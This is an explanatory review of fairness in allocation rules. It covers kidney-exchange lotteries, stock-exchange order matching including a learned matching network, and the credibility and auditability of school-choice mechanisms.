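The difficulty of computing a fair lottery depends mainly on the difficulty of finding a single best plan. For swaps, fast methods exist, and Chang and colleagues extend them to programmes that give some patients or matches extra weight. A best plan is still quick to find if the programme adds chains of at most two transplants. With cycles or chains of three, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Making the lottery fair adds relatively little difficulty, because a programme with software that finds a best plan can get as close as it likes to the fairest lottery by running that software a manageable number of times. For a pool of 200 pairs and ten altruistic donors, computing the leximin lottery took about ten seconds on a laptop.

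In these pools, the leximin lottery gave a one-in-five chance to pairs that the ordinary software almost never chose. Chang and colleagues also simulated a programme that new pairs joined every month, which allowed only swaps and used weights like those used in practice. About 1,243 patients got a kidney under either method, but the lottery modestly shortened their waits. The average wait fell from 3.7 to 3.5 months, and the wait that one in ten of them exceeded fell from 11.1 to 10.4 months.

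The evidence conflicts on whether a programme can get the same benefit more easily by shuffling the order in which pairs enter the software. Chang and colleagues found that shuffling came close to the leximin lottery and shortened waits just as much. In almost all of the 70-pair pools that Demeulemeester and colleagues tested, shuffling gave the unluckiest pair less than 5% of the chance that the best lottery could guarantee. The two teams used different pools and formulations of the problem. Chang and colleagues also looked mainly at chances across the whole pool, which one neglected pair hardly affects.

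Random serial dictatorship is safer and almost as simple. The software starts with all the optimal plans and puts the pairs in a random order. It then goes down the list, keeping only the remaining plans that include each pair, if there are any. In the tests by Demeulemeester and colleagues, the unluckiest pair always had at least 40% of the best guaranteed chance, and a draw took about as long as finding one plan. The method is also easy to explain to patients, though they would still need some proof that the order was random.

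A programme may aim for fairness between groups as well as between individuals. Women who have given birth are more likely to have antibodies that make them hard to match, so giving men and women the same overall chance of a kidney would mean favouring hard-to-match women over equally hard-to-match men. Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, propose equalising the chances of men and women only among patients whose antibodies make them about equally hard to match. In their model, the share of transplants lost to this rule falls to zero in very large pools if blood types are distributed in the same way in both groups. If they are not, the guarantee is weak. Suppose there are equally many men and women at some antibody level, and a certain combination of patient and donor blood types accounts for 30% of one group's pairs and 20% of the other's.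 The proven upper limit on the loss is then at least 20%.

The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit, and Zhang and colleagues report a fairly small one in their simulations. But their proofs assume that any donor and patient with suitable blood types have the same fixed chance of being compatible, so possible matches become plentiful as the pool grows. Real pools can have fewer possible matches than modelled ones. The pools Chang and colleagues drew from historical records had about a quarter as many as the artificial pools they generated for comparison.

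### Letting the public break ties

A programme could also break ties in favour of the patients it thinks should come first. To learn who the public thinks these should be, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name characteristics that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider, and others that it ought not to. Age came up most often among those to consider, with 80 mentions, but the question had given age as an example. Next were health-related behaviour (53) and general health (44).

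Freedman and colleagues then described eight imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. Another 289 people saw every possible pair of these patients and chose which one should get a kidney. The team used the answers to estimate a score for each patient, with a model in which the probability that someone prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is *p*(*i*) ÷ (*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*)). They also tried a second set of scores, which kept the patients in the same order but made the gaps between scores tiny and equal.

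| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Estimated score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
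| 70 | 5 a day | none | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The scores measure how often people would choose one patient over another, not how much more one patient's life matters. Nobody had asked people, for instance, whether one patient of a higher-scoring type should come before two of a lower-scoring type. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their software first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the plan with the highest total score among those that reached this number.

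In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but the scores changed which pairs did. Patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type, whereas without the scores there was almost no difference. The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match whatever their score.

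Replacing the scores with the evenly spaced weights made very little difference, so the order of the patients mattered much more than the exact numbers. For swaps between two pairs, this follows from a result that Roth and colleagues use, which is that going down the priority list always produces a plan with the highest total weight, as long as the weights respect the order. With longer cycles, the numbers can matter. For example, one plan might serve a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while the only alternative serves two of the second type. The first plan has the higher total under the estimated scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced weights (1.998 to 1.993). The simulations suggest that such conflicts rarely affect the results.

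A committee that adopted this method could therefore worry less about the exact weights, but it would still have to defend the order. Survey respondents put a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had had skin cancer ahead of a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. Many doctors and patients might object to ranking people by their past drinking. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real programme. They write that patients, donors and surgeons should have a say, and that whoever sets the order should have expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission.

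### From exact ties to uncertain predictions

More detailed weights produce fewer exact ties. If a model predicts that one patient would gain 6.0 years of life from a kidney and another 5.8, software that maximises predicted years will always choose the first. But such predictions are uncertain. Suppose each patient's true gain is normally distributed around the prediction, with a standard deviation of one year, and the two errors are independent. The difference between the true gains then has a mean of 0.2 years and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 years, so there is a 44% chance that the second patient would gain more.

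This does not yet justify a lottery. If the predictions are right on average, the first patient is still expected to benefit more, and tossing a coin would lose an average of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. To defend the lottery, one needs a reason to care about the second patient's chance as well as the expected total.

The philosopher John Broome offered such a reason in his 1990 paper *Fairness*. He distinguishes a person's claim to a good, which is a duty owed to that person, from other reasons for giving it to them, such as the benefit to society. In his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A programme cannot divide a kidney this way, but it can divide the chance of getting it, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He argues that if people with equal claims should have equal chances, it is implausible that someone whose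 claim is only slightly weaker should have none. He therefore favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this argument to allocation by prediction. Even if we agree on what gives someone a claim, a model can only estimate how strong it is. The data may be poor, or may contain few people like the patient. Models that are equally accurate overall can also give different estimates for the same person. An allocator that always follows one model's ranking treats these estimates as facts, which disadvantages the people whose claims the model underestimates.

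If many institutions use the same model, or one institution uses it repeatedly, the people it underrates bear the effects of its errors each time. Jain and colleagues mention hiring, where one company supplied screening software to over 60% of the Fortune 100, so a person whom the software underrates may be turned down everywhere. Separate lotteries spread the rejections over more people. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected benefit by 2% cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by over 20%.

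### The cost in lives

Allocating kidneys by lottery can lead to more deaths than giving them to the patients most likely to survive. Suppose two patients compete for each of many kidneys, and whoever misses out dies. With the kidney, one patient would have a 60% chance of survival and the other a 40% chance. If the first always gets it, 60 people survive for every 100 kidneys. If a lottery gives the first patient a 60% chance of getting the kidney and the second a 40% chance, only 52 survive. The lottery respects everybody's claims, but that may not console the families of the eight additional people who die.

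The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can also be unfair. If one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a finger, it would be very unfair for the second person to win. Jain and colleagues accept this and propose a partial lottery, in which people with very strong claims get the good outright, people with very weak claims are excluded, and chance decides only among those near the cut-off.

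They tested the idea on Swiss data from 2003, imagining a programme with places for a quarter of unemployed people, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Giving half of the places to those at highest risk and the other half by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this figure by 0.8%.

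In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different halves of the training data. People whom all the models selected got a place. Those whom only some selected entered a lottery, and their odds rose with the number of models that had selected them. With one type of model, this lottery decided 32% of the places, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, it decided 74% of the places, and accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The share of places left to chance under this method depends on the type of model an institution uses. A loss of accuracy that seems small for job training may not be acceptable for kidneys.

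Jain and colleagues also reply that the loss from a lottery may be illusory, because the predictions used to estimate it are unreliable. This is only partly convincing. If a model is biased against some group, its estimate of the loss is biased too, and the true loss could be zero. But random errors don't remove the loss. In the example with 6.0 and 5.8 years, the average loss is still five weeks, which would add up to 1,000 years of life over 10,000 such decisions.

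Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what one thinks a claim is. Someone who cares only about lives or years of life can accept a lottery for exact ties, where it sacrifices neither, but has no reason to use one more widely unless it brings some other benefit. Broome does not think that fairness always comes first. *Treating Broome Fairly* notes that his theory implies fairness would be perfectly achieved if nobody got the good, and hardly anyone would throw a kidney away for that reason. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, treats this implication as a defect of the theory and argues that fairness cannot depend only on how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another.

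Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that a lottery can add to fairness, but counts this only after everything possible has been done to make the outcome itself fair. On this view, a coin toss could still decide between A and C if their claims are equal, but a lottery that might pass over someone with a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

A programme that wants to use lotteries for near-ties has to decide how small a gap in predicted benefit counts as a near-tie. With the same errors of one year, a patient whose predicted benefit is one year lower than another's still has a 24% chance of gaining more. If the gap is two years, the chance is 8%. Statisticians can calculate these probabilities, but the programme has to choose the gap at which it excludes a patient from the lottery.

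## Order matching: first come, first served, and a learned alternative

If two traders ask the same price for a share, most stock exchanges serve the order they received first, even if the other arrived only a few millionths of a second later. They do not draw lots for near-ties, as a kidney programme might.

### The order book

A trader who is willing to wait sends the exchange a limit order, which names a share, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and the worst price the trader will accept. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in an order book. When someone offers to pay at least as much as a waiting seller asks, software called the matching engine makes a trade at the seller's price. If several waiting sellers qualify, most exchanges apply price-time priority, which fills the lowest-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Under this rule, a given sequence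 of orders has only one correct list of trades.

Suppose Dora offers 100 shares at 10.00, and a moment later Emil offers 100 at the same price. A buyer then wants 100 shares at 10.00.

| Rule | Dora sells | Emil sells |
|---|---|---|
| Time priority | 100 | 0 |
| Pro-rata sharing | 50 | 50 |
| Random draw within a batch | 100 or 0, with equal chances | whatever Dora does not |

Pro-rata sharing divides the trade in proportion to the size of the orders. Because shares can be divided, unlike kidneys, Dora and Emil can each receive for certain what the draw would give them on average. But pro-rata sharing also encourages traders to exaggerate their orders. If Emil offers 300 shares when he only wants to sell 100, he sells 75 of the buyer's 100, though he risks having to sell all 300 if a larger buyer arrives. Under time priority, inflating his order wouldn't help him, but submitting it sooner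 would.

### One queue for everyone

The case for time priority is that it treats every order alike. The engine doesn't consider who sent an order, how rich the sender is or how badly they want to trade, so orders from a pension fund and a bank join the same queue. The rule also rewards whoever commits to a price first, and that commitment gives others an order to trade against.

Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, recall that in 2004 all the major market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange were fined a total of more than $240 million for breaking this order by trading on their own account ahead of customers. American rules don't explicitly require time priority, but nearly every exchange uses it. One exception, run by Cboe, puts retail traders first.

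Mizrach and Yoshida also studied a market without time priority. On Ethereum, a public ledger that records transactions in blocks, companies called builders choose the order of transactions within each block and can profit from it. In a "sandwich attack", someone sees a pending purchase, buys just before it, and sells just after it has pushed up the price. These attacks happen more than once every two blocks on average. On the day that Mizrach and Yoshida use to illustrate their model, the time a transaction joined the pool of pending ones did not help predict its place in the block. They estimate that users would have to pay nearly $7.2 million a month in extra fees to undo the effects of reordering.

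### Races for stale prices

Time priority treats orders equally, but some traders can pay to arrive sooner. Suppose Dora is offering shares at 10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago, and everyone who sees the jump knows that her shares are now worth 10.02. Dora tries to cancel her offer while nine firms try to buy at the old price. The engine handles messages one at a time, so even if all ten are equally fast, Dora's cancellation gets in first only one time in ten. To cover such losses, she has to offer everyone slightly worse prices all day.

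Economists call this latency arbitrage. It gives each firm a reason to invest in speed, because a slow firm loses to its faster rivals. Firms buy microwave links, computers beside the matching engine and direct data feeds. If they all do this, their advantages cancel out, but they have still paid for the equipment. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) compares direct feeds with the consolidated public feed in the United States. In 2015–2016, news of a price change took tens of microseconds (millionths of a second) to reach subscribers to direct feeds and about 1,128 microseconds to reach users of the public feed, which has since become faster.

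Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used a fuller record of about 2.2 billion messages between the London Stock Exchange and its traders, covering the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote at almost the same time and some succeeded while others failed.

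The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost roughly 0.005% of the value traded overall, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They think this matters to large investors but not to households saving for retirement. They calculate that ending the races would lower the cost of trading against waiting orders by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They extrapolated these global figures from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

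*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) finds an average of 68 opportunities for such races per stock per day in a sample of 120 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. It infers them from price movements rather than failed messages, so the figure isn't comparable with London's.

"First come, first served" also sometimes fails at this speed. In about 4% of races in the London data, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's. Messages pass through parallel gateways, which take randomly varying times to check them, and the engine serves them in the order they emerge. The engine can therefore apply time priority correctly and still serve the later arrival first. Traders can't see the timestamps that would show this.

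### Batches and delays

One proposed remedy makes small differences in arrival time irrelevant. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous, and trades them all at a single price (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). If there are too many orders at that price, it divides the trades pro rata, though an exchange could also draw lots. In Dora's case, the nine firms would have to outbid each other. Since they all know the shares are worth 10.02, the price would rise to about that level, and Dora would lose little or nothing even if she failed to cancel.

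The drawback of batch auctions is that nobody can trade between them. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) models traders with different waiting costs. In this model, batch auctions leave traders worse off overall than continuous trading does. If auctions are *T* apart, each trader waits *T*/2 on average, so *N* traders with an average waiting cost of *C* per unit of time lose *N* · *C* · *T*/2 in total. Some also fail to trade when there are unequal numbers of buyers and sellers at the auction price, and this risk keeps others away. The result holds for moderate numbers of traders and limited differences in how they value the shares.

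Shorter batches mean shorter waits. A one-millisecond batch would delay traders by half a millisecond on average, which no human would notice, yet it would last at least 100 times as long as the winning margin in a typical London race. The risk of not trading may not shrink in the same way, so it seems the more serious objection to very short batches.

Waiting lists for organs may call for a different rule. Aldridge discusses a model by the economist Jacob Leshno in which serving people in random order can be better than first come, first served. Random order makes waiting times fluctuate less, so fewer people accept an unsuitable item to avoid a long wait. Aldridge argues that this doesn't carry over to exchanges, where a trader in a hurry can accept a worse price and trade immediately, an option that a patient waiting for a kidney doesn't have.

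Some practical evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. According to research that Aldridge summarises, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. In 2014 Taiwan's batches lasted five seconds, about half a million times as long as a typical winning margin in London, so the switch provides little evidence about batches of a millisecond.

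The American exchange IEX trades continuously but delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. According to IEX's *Innovation* page, it does this by sending orders through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre. Price data from other exchanges reach IEX without the delay, so if Dora has chosen a suitable type of order, IEX's software can raise her price before the nine firms' orders arrive. If the price data were delayed too, the race would continue, because an equal delay doesn't change who arrives first.

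Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, just under IEX's delay, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities had challenged the regulator's decision to let IEX use this design for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Its lawyer argued that the rule discriminated "in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The court rejected the challenge in May 2026.

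Citadel's complaint resembles the one against time priority because both are about who benefits from a rule that applies to everyone. Every order passes through the same coil, but the repricing software mainly helps traders who, like Dora, have quotes waiting.

### A network trained to match orders

Batch auctions and delays are still written rules. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network to match orders while limiting how unequal the results may be. The system, CPO-FOAM, takes the order book and recent fairness statistics as input and sets each waiting order's chance of being matched with an incoming order.

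The network learns by trial and error in a simulated market. Its reward measures market quality: a small gap between buying and selling prices, many shares on offer, a high proportion of orders filled and many orders handled per second. The goal of training is to raise this reward while keeping each of several unfairness scores below a limit. If a score exceeds its limit, a controller sets a stricter target for the next round.

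One cost is meant to enforce demographic parity, which requires two groups of traders to have their orders filled at the same rate. Cheng and colleagues group traders by an indicator of speed, by order size or by type of participant. Let *x* be the total weight that the network gives to possible matches for an incoming order, and let *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ be the groups' recent arrival rates. The cost is

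(*x*/*μ*₁ if the order is from group 1, otherwise 0, minus *x*/*μ*₀ if it is from group 0, otherwise 0)².

This formula doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Each order belongs to only one group, so one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose each group sends half of the orders and the network gives all of them a weight of 0.8. The groups fare equally well, yet each order adds a penalty of (0.8 ÷ 0.5)², or 2.56. The penalty would be zero only if the network filled nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that only one group counts at a time and add up the penalties over many orders, but squares are never negative, so the penalties cannot cancel out. The paper also reports the gap between the groups, which is a more direct measure of parity.

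Cheng and colleagues compared CPO-FOAM with other methods on data from the Nasdaq exchange and from cryptocurrency markets. They recorded how often each method broke a fairness limit and what share of orders it filled:

| Method | Violations, Nasdaq | Orders filled, Nasdaq | Violations, crypto | Orders filled, crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 100% | 42% | 84.1% | 58.2% |
| Pro-rata sharing | 100% | 38% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
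| Batch auction | not tested | not tested | 22.5% | 48.9% |
| Random matching | not tested | not tested | 0% | 15.2% |
| Network without fairness limits | 100% | 95% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| CPO-FOAM | 2.5% | 91% | 3.2% | 88.5% |

Random matching never broke a limit, but it filled few orders from anyone.

Cheng and colleagues label their paper a work in progress, and several of them work for the AI company FLock.io or the trading company deluthium.ai. The Nasdaq test used order books reconstructed from 60 days of trading rather than a live exchange, and reserved the last ten days for the final evaluation. Some of the figures for the written rules also look odd. First in, first out handled only 4,200 orders a second in the simulation, whereas *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) finds that the matching engine of the futures exchange CME often processes consecutive transactions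 within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. If the 4,200 is meant to measure capacity, we can learn little from it about real exchanges.

"Provably fair" is also a stronger claim than the proof supports. Under assumptions about the data, Cheng and colleagues prove that their controller cancels out a constant error over the course of training. The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular trade is fair. In simulated news shocks, the network broke a limit 6.8% of the time.

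### When following the rule counts as a violation

The simulated exchange could have served every order in turn and still had a 100% violation rate. Suppose one fast trader and one slow trader compete for each of 100 sales, and the fast trader's order arrives first 80 times. Under time priority, fast traders fill 80% of their orders and slow traders fill 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points even though the engine has followed the rule perfectly. To close the gap, the engine would have to pass over the earlier order in 30 of the 80 contests that fast traders won. The exchange would then pass an audit for parity but show 30 errors in an audit for time priority.

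Time priority can also fail a test of individual fairness, which ignores groups and requires similar allocations in similar situations. A microsecond can decide whether Emil sells 100 shares or none. If arriving early gives a trader a claim, Broome's objection to giving someone with a slightly weaker claim no chance at all applies here. Cheng and colleagues include a limit on individual unfairness but don't say which limits first in, first out broke on the Nasdaq data, so its 100% may reflect this kind of unfairness as well as gaps between groups.

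It isn't obvious that groups of traders are owed equal results. Unlike a person's race, a firm's spending on speed is a choice, and a slow trader may be a wealthy fund that doesn't need to hurry. Firms could also change groups, by splitting up large orders if the network favoured small ones or by holding some back if it favoured slow ones. Recorded orders can't show this, because the traders who sent them were responding to a different rule, much as families' school lists depend on how the district assigns places.

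Batch auctions reduce the advantage of speed without sorting traders into groups. In the cryptocurrency test, the gap between groups was 0.245 with first-in, first-out matching, 0.091 with batch auctions and 0.021 with CPO-FOAM. But the batch auctions took 12 seconds and filled far fewer orders than CPO-FOAM. An exchange that wanted CPO-FOAM's smaller gap would have to decide who belongs to which group and explain to Dora why her earlier order lost to Emil's.

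## What participants can check for themselves

In 2015, school officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the city's school lottery. Sirguiado and Xie (2026) recount in *Credibility in School Choice* that after this became public, a new head of the school system bypassed the same process in 2017 to place his daughter. A family that had lost in the lottery could not have noticed either case, because its letter would have looked the same if it had lost fairly.

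In Boston, an error in the grading system affected more than 100 applicants to the city's selective exam schools in 2019 and 2020. Some missed places they had earned, and others got in although they weren't eligible. According to *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller 2026), one pupil's tutor discovered the problem by noticing that the pupil's grades did not fit the official admissions score. Despite an external audit, the district made a similar mistake in 2023, when it misinformed dozens of pupils about whether they could apply.

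In 2020, new software in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated how far children lived from schools and assigned nearly 450 of them to the wrong schools. External reviewers later found that parents, managers and politicians had also put improper pressure on individual case officers. None of the placements the reviewers sampled was wrong for that reason, according to the city's summary of the review (Göteborgs Stad, *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar*, 2020).

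Gothenburg's software assigned a school place to the son of Charlotta Kronblad, who wrote the chapter on the city in *Algorithmic Rule* (eds. Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). She sued the city over the code as a whole instead of appealing against his place. In a text published by the think tank FEPS, she argues that individual appeals can never correct a systematic error. Chains of dependent decisions are normal under deferred acceptance, and she asks how a parent would recognise a wrong decision when it "may depend on another faulty decision five steps down the chain".

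### Departures that nobody can detect

Economists' work on what participants can detect began with auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose you bid $100 by post, win, and get a bill for $99. You can't tell whether someone else bid $99 or the next bid was $60 and the auctioneer invented a higher one. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

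Akbarpour and Li say that a bidder's observations have an innocent explanation if some set of bids by other people would have produced them under the announced rules. A safe deviation is a departure from those rules that leaves every participant with an innocent explanation, so nobody can detect it from what they see. A mechanism is credible if its operator has no safe deviation. For auctions, Akbarpour and Li count only deviations that would profit the auctioneer.

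A first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, is credible because he can check the price against what he bid. But it isn't strategy-proof, since bidders gain by offering less than the object is worth to them. An ascending auction is both credible and strategy-proof, but it takes many rounds. It is credible because an auctioneer who invents a bid to push up the price risks losing the last real bidder. Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction can be credible, strategy-proof and finished in a single round if it maximises the seller's expected revenue and charges only the winner.

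School districts that use deferred acceptance also want families to rank schools honestly in a single round. Möller applied the idea of a safe deviation to these districts. A district has no revenue to maximise, so he counts every undetectable departure from the rule, whether deliberate or accidental. Sirguiado and Xie, who are concerned with favouritism, count only undetectable departures that leave at least one pupil better off. Their basic models assume that families know the rule, the number of seats and everyone's priorities, but not how other families ranked the schools.

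In the original example, Ana has top priority at both X and Y, while Ben comes before Cy at Y but after him at X. Deferred acceptance gives Ana X, Ben Y and Cy Z. Suppose an official does Cy's parents a favour by giving Cy his first choice, Y, and sending Ben to Z.

If each family sees only its own result, this is a safe deviation. Ben can suppose that Ana listed Y first and Cy listed X first. Ana outranks him at Y and Cy outranks him at X, so the announced rule would then have sent him to Z. Ana and Cy can explain their own results just as easily, since each got their first choice.

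If Ben sees the whole assignment, he finds Cy at Y, a school that Ben wanted and where he has higher priority than Cy. Deferred acceptance never produces that result, whatever the others listed, so Ben can prove that the rule was broken without seeing anyone else's list.

### When everyone sees the whole assignment

Sirguiado and Xie call one rule more credible than another if, whenever the first leaves room for a safe deviation, the second does too. This comparison doesn't measure how much damage an operator could do, so a rule that lets him misplace one child counts the same as a rule that lets him misplace a thousand. Sirguiado and Xie compare deferred acceptance with the Boston mechanism, top trading cycles, and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which improves on the result of deferred acceptance by making swaps that priorities would otherwise block.

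| What each family sees | Deferred acceptance or Boston? | Deferred acceptance or the two efficient rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Every child's place | Deferred acceptance | Deferred acceptance |
| Only its own child's place | Deferred acceptance | The efficient rules |
| Every child's place, but not other children's lottery numbers | Deferred acceptance | No general ranking |

With full disclosure, deferred acceptance is the only credible rule of the four. Any unstable allocation would give some child a complaint like Ben's, so the operator can deviate undetected only by choosing another stable allocation. But deferred acceptance already gives every pupil the best place he or she could have in any stable allocation. Any other stable allocation would make some pupils worse off and none better off, so an official couldn't use it to do a pupil a favour.

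Under the Boston mechanism, Ben's complaint would not prove that the official had broken the rule. If all three are honest, that mechanism gives Y to Cy and Z to Ben, because Cy listed Y first. Suppose the official favours Ben and gives him Y, leaving Cy with Z. Cy sees Ben at Y but can suppose that Ben listed it first, in which case Ben's higher priority would have won him the seat. Ben can suppose that Cy listed Z first. No one can tell that the official broke the rule, even though everyone sees the whole assignment. Sirguiado and Xie prove that deferred acceptance is strictly more credible than the Boston mechanism however much families see.

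Top trading cycles has a similar weakness because families can't see who wanted to trade. Suppose Y ranks Ben first, then Cy, then Ana, and X still ranks Ana first. Ana wants Y most and X next, Ben will accept only X, and Cy lists Y first. Ana and Ben should trade, with Ana getting Y and Ben getting X. The official can block the trade by giving X to Ana and Y to Cy, which leaves Ben without a place. Neither Ana nor Ben can tell that he did this, because Ana can suppose that Ben wanted neither school, and Ben can suppose that Ana preferred X.

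### When families see only their own result

The order reverses when each family sees only its own child's place. Top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance are then strictly more credible than deferred acceptance. Sirguiado and Xie think most real systems are closer to this case than to full disclosure, and suggest that the two efficient rules may be preferable there.

The proof uses the fact that if a pupil could get a place under either efficient rule, she could also get it under deferred acceptance, given some set of lists from the other pupils. Seeing only her own place therefore gives her no extra grounds for suspicion under deferred acceptance. An efficient rule has already made every swap that would help some pupils and hurt none, so the operator can favour one child only by hurting another. Deferred acceptance leaves some of these swaps unmade, so the operator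 can use them to favour some pupils without hurting others.

In the earlier variant of the example, Ana has top priority at X and Ben at Y, but each prefers the other's school. Deferred acceptance blocks the swap because of Cy's priority at X. An official could secretly make the swap, giving Ana and Ben their first choices and leaving Cy at Z, as before. Under top trading cycles, the swap has already happened, and no safe deviation would help anyone. Ana would know something was wrong if she got anything worse than X, and Ben if he got anything worse than Y, so the official could only undo the swap.

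This makes the reversal less worrying for deferred acceptance than it sounds. In this variant, which closely follows one of Sirguiado and Xie's examples, the extra deviation improves two children's places and changes nobody else's. Cy still has a grievance if his priority is a claim against Ben, but few parents would call the deviation corruption. The favour that takes Ben's seat in the original example would also go unnoticed under top trading cycles if families saw only their own results. A district that changed rules to gain credibility would still be open to the kind of favouritism seen in Washington.

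Partial disclosure may not help much either. If Ana and Ben see the whole assignment and Cy does not, the secret swap is still safe, because only Cy has a complaint. Sirguiado and Xie conclude that any rule that always produces stable allocations can allow a safe deviation when even one pupil can't see the full list.

An operator can also hand out unused seats. Some systems cap the number of majority pupils at a school. Others reserve seats for minority pupils but let majority pupils take any that remain. Deferred acceptance is credible with either policy if everyone sees the whole assignment. If families see only their own child's place and those of some minority pupils, Sirguiado and Xie find that reserves are more credible than equivalent caps, partly because caps can leave seats empty. They compare the caps with China's former admissions scheme for students with artistic talent. Universities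 had to disclose who qualified, but suspicions of favouritism persisted, and China ended the scheme in 2024.

### Hidden lottery numbers

Lotteries weaken the case for deferred acceptance under full disclosure. Suppose Ben and Cy belong to the same priority group at Y, along with a hundred other children, and Ben knows that he came fortieth in the draw. When he sees Cy at Y, he can't tell whether Cy came twelfth or eightieth. If an official gave Cy the seat as a favour, Ben couldn't rule out that Cy had drawn a better number, even though the whole assignment is public.

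If every school treats all applicants as tied and holds its own lottery, the two efficient rules are more credible than deferred acceptance, no matter how much of the assignment families can see. If all schools share a single draw, the three rules become the same. Pupils choose in the order of their lottery numbers, and each takes the place they most prefer among those left. So the choice between one draw and several, which New York faced, also affects whether one rule is more credible than another.

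Sirguiado and Xie recommend that a district relying on deferred acceptance for its credibility disclose enough about the draw for pupils to check their places. If everyone's numbers were public, Ben could check that the district had followed the order, but not that the order was random. A kidney patient who loses a coin toss between two equally good plans can't check that the toss was random either, and has no list of other patients to look at.

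### Comparing notes

Participants can also combine what they know. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) measures how many would have to do so to detect a deviation from the announced rule. A group detects a deviation if its members' reports and results, taken together, are inconsistent with the rule no matter what everyone else reported. The auditability index is the smallest number *n* such that, for every possible set of reports and every deviation, some group of at most *n* people can detect the deviation.

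The Boston mechanism has an index of 2, the best any rule for allocating such places can achieve without violating very basic notions of efficiency. If the district wrongly refuses a pupil a seat, she can compare forms with a child who got it. She will find that the other child either ranked the school lower than she did, or ranked it equally high but had lower priority.

Deferred acceptance has the worst possible index, equal to the number of participants. Suppose Ana lives next to school X and wants Y, Ben lives next to Y and wants Z, and Cy lives next to Z and wants X. Each has top priority at the nearby school and lists it second. Everyone should get their first choice, but a software error assigns each of them to the school next door.

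Ana and Ben can show each other everything they have and still find nothing wrong, because Cy's form could explain their assignments. If Cy had listed Z first, he would have kept Ben out of it, Ben would have claimed Y, and Ana would have ended up at X. Any other pair could explain their assignments with a similar assumption about the third child's form. In a ring of a hundred children, ninety-nine could pool their forms and still not detect the error. Publishing the assignment wouldn't help, because everyone would see a child with higher priority in the seat they wanted.

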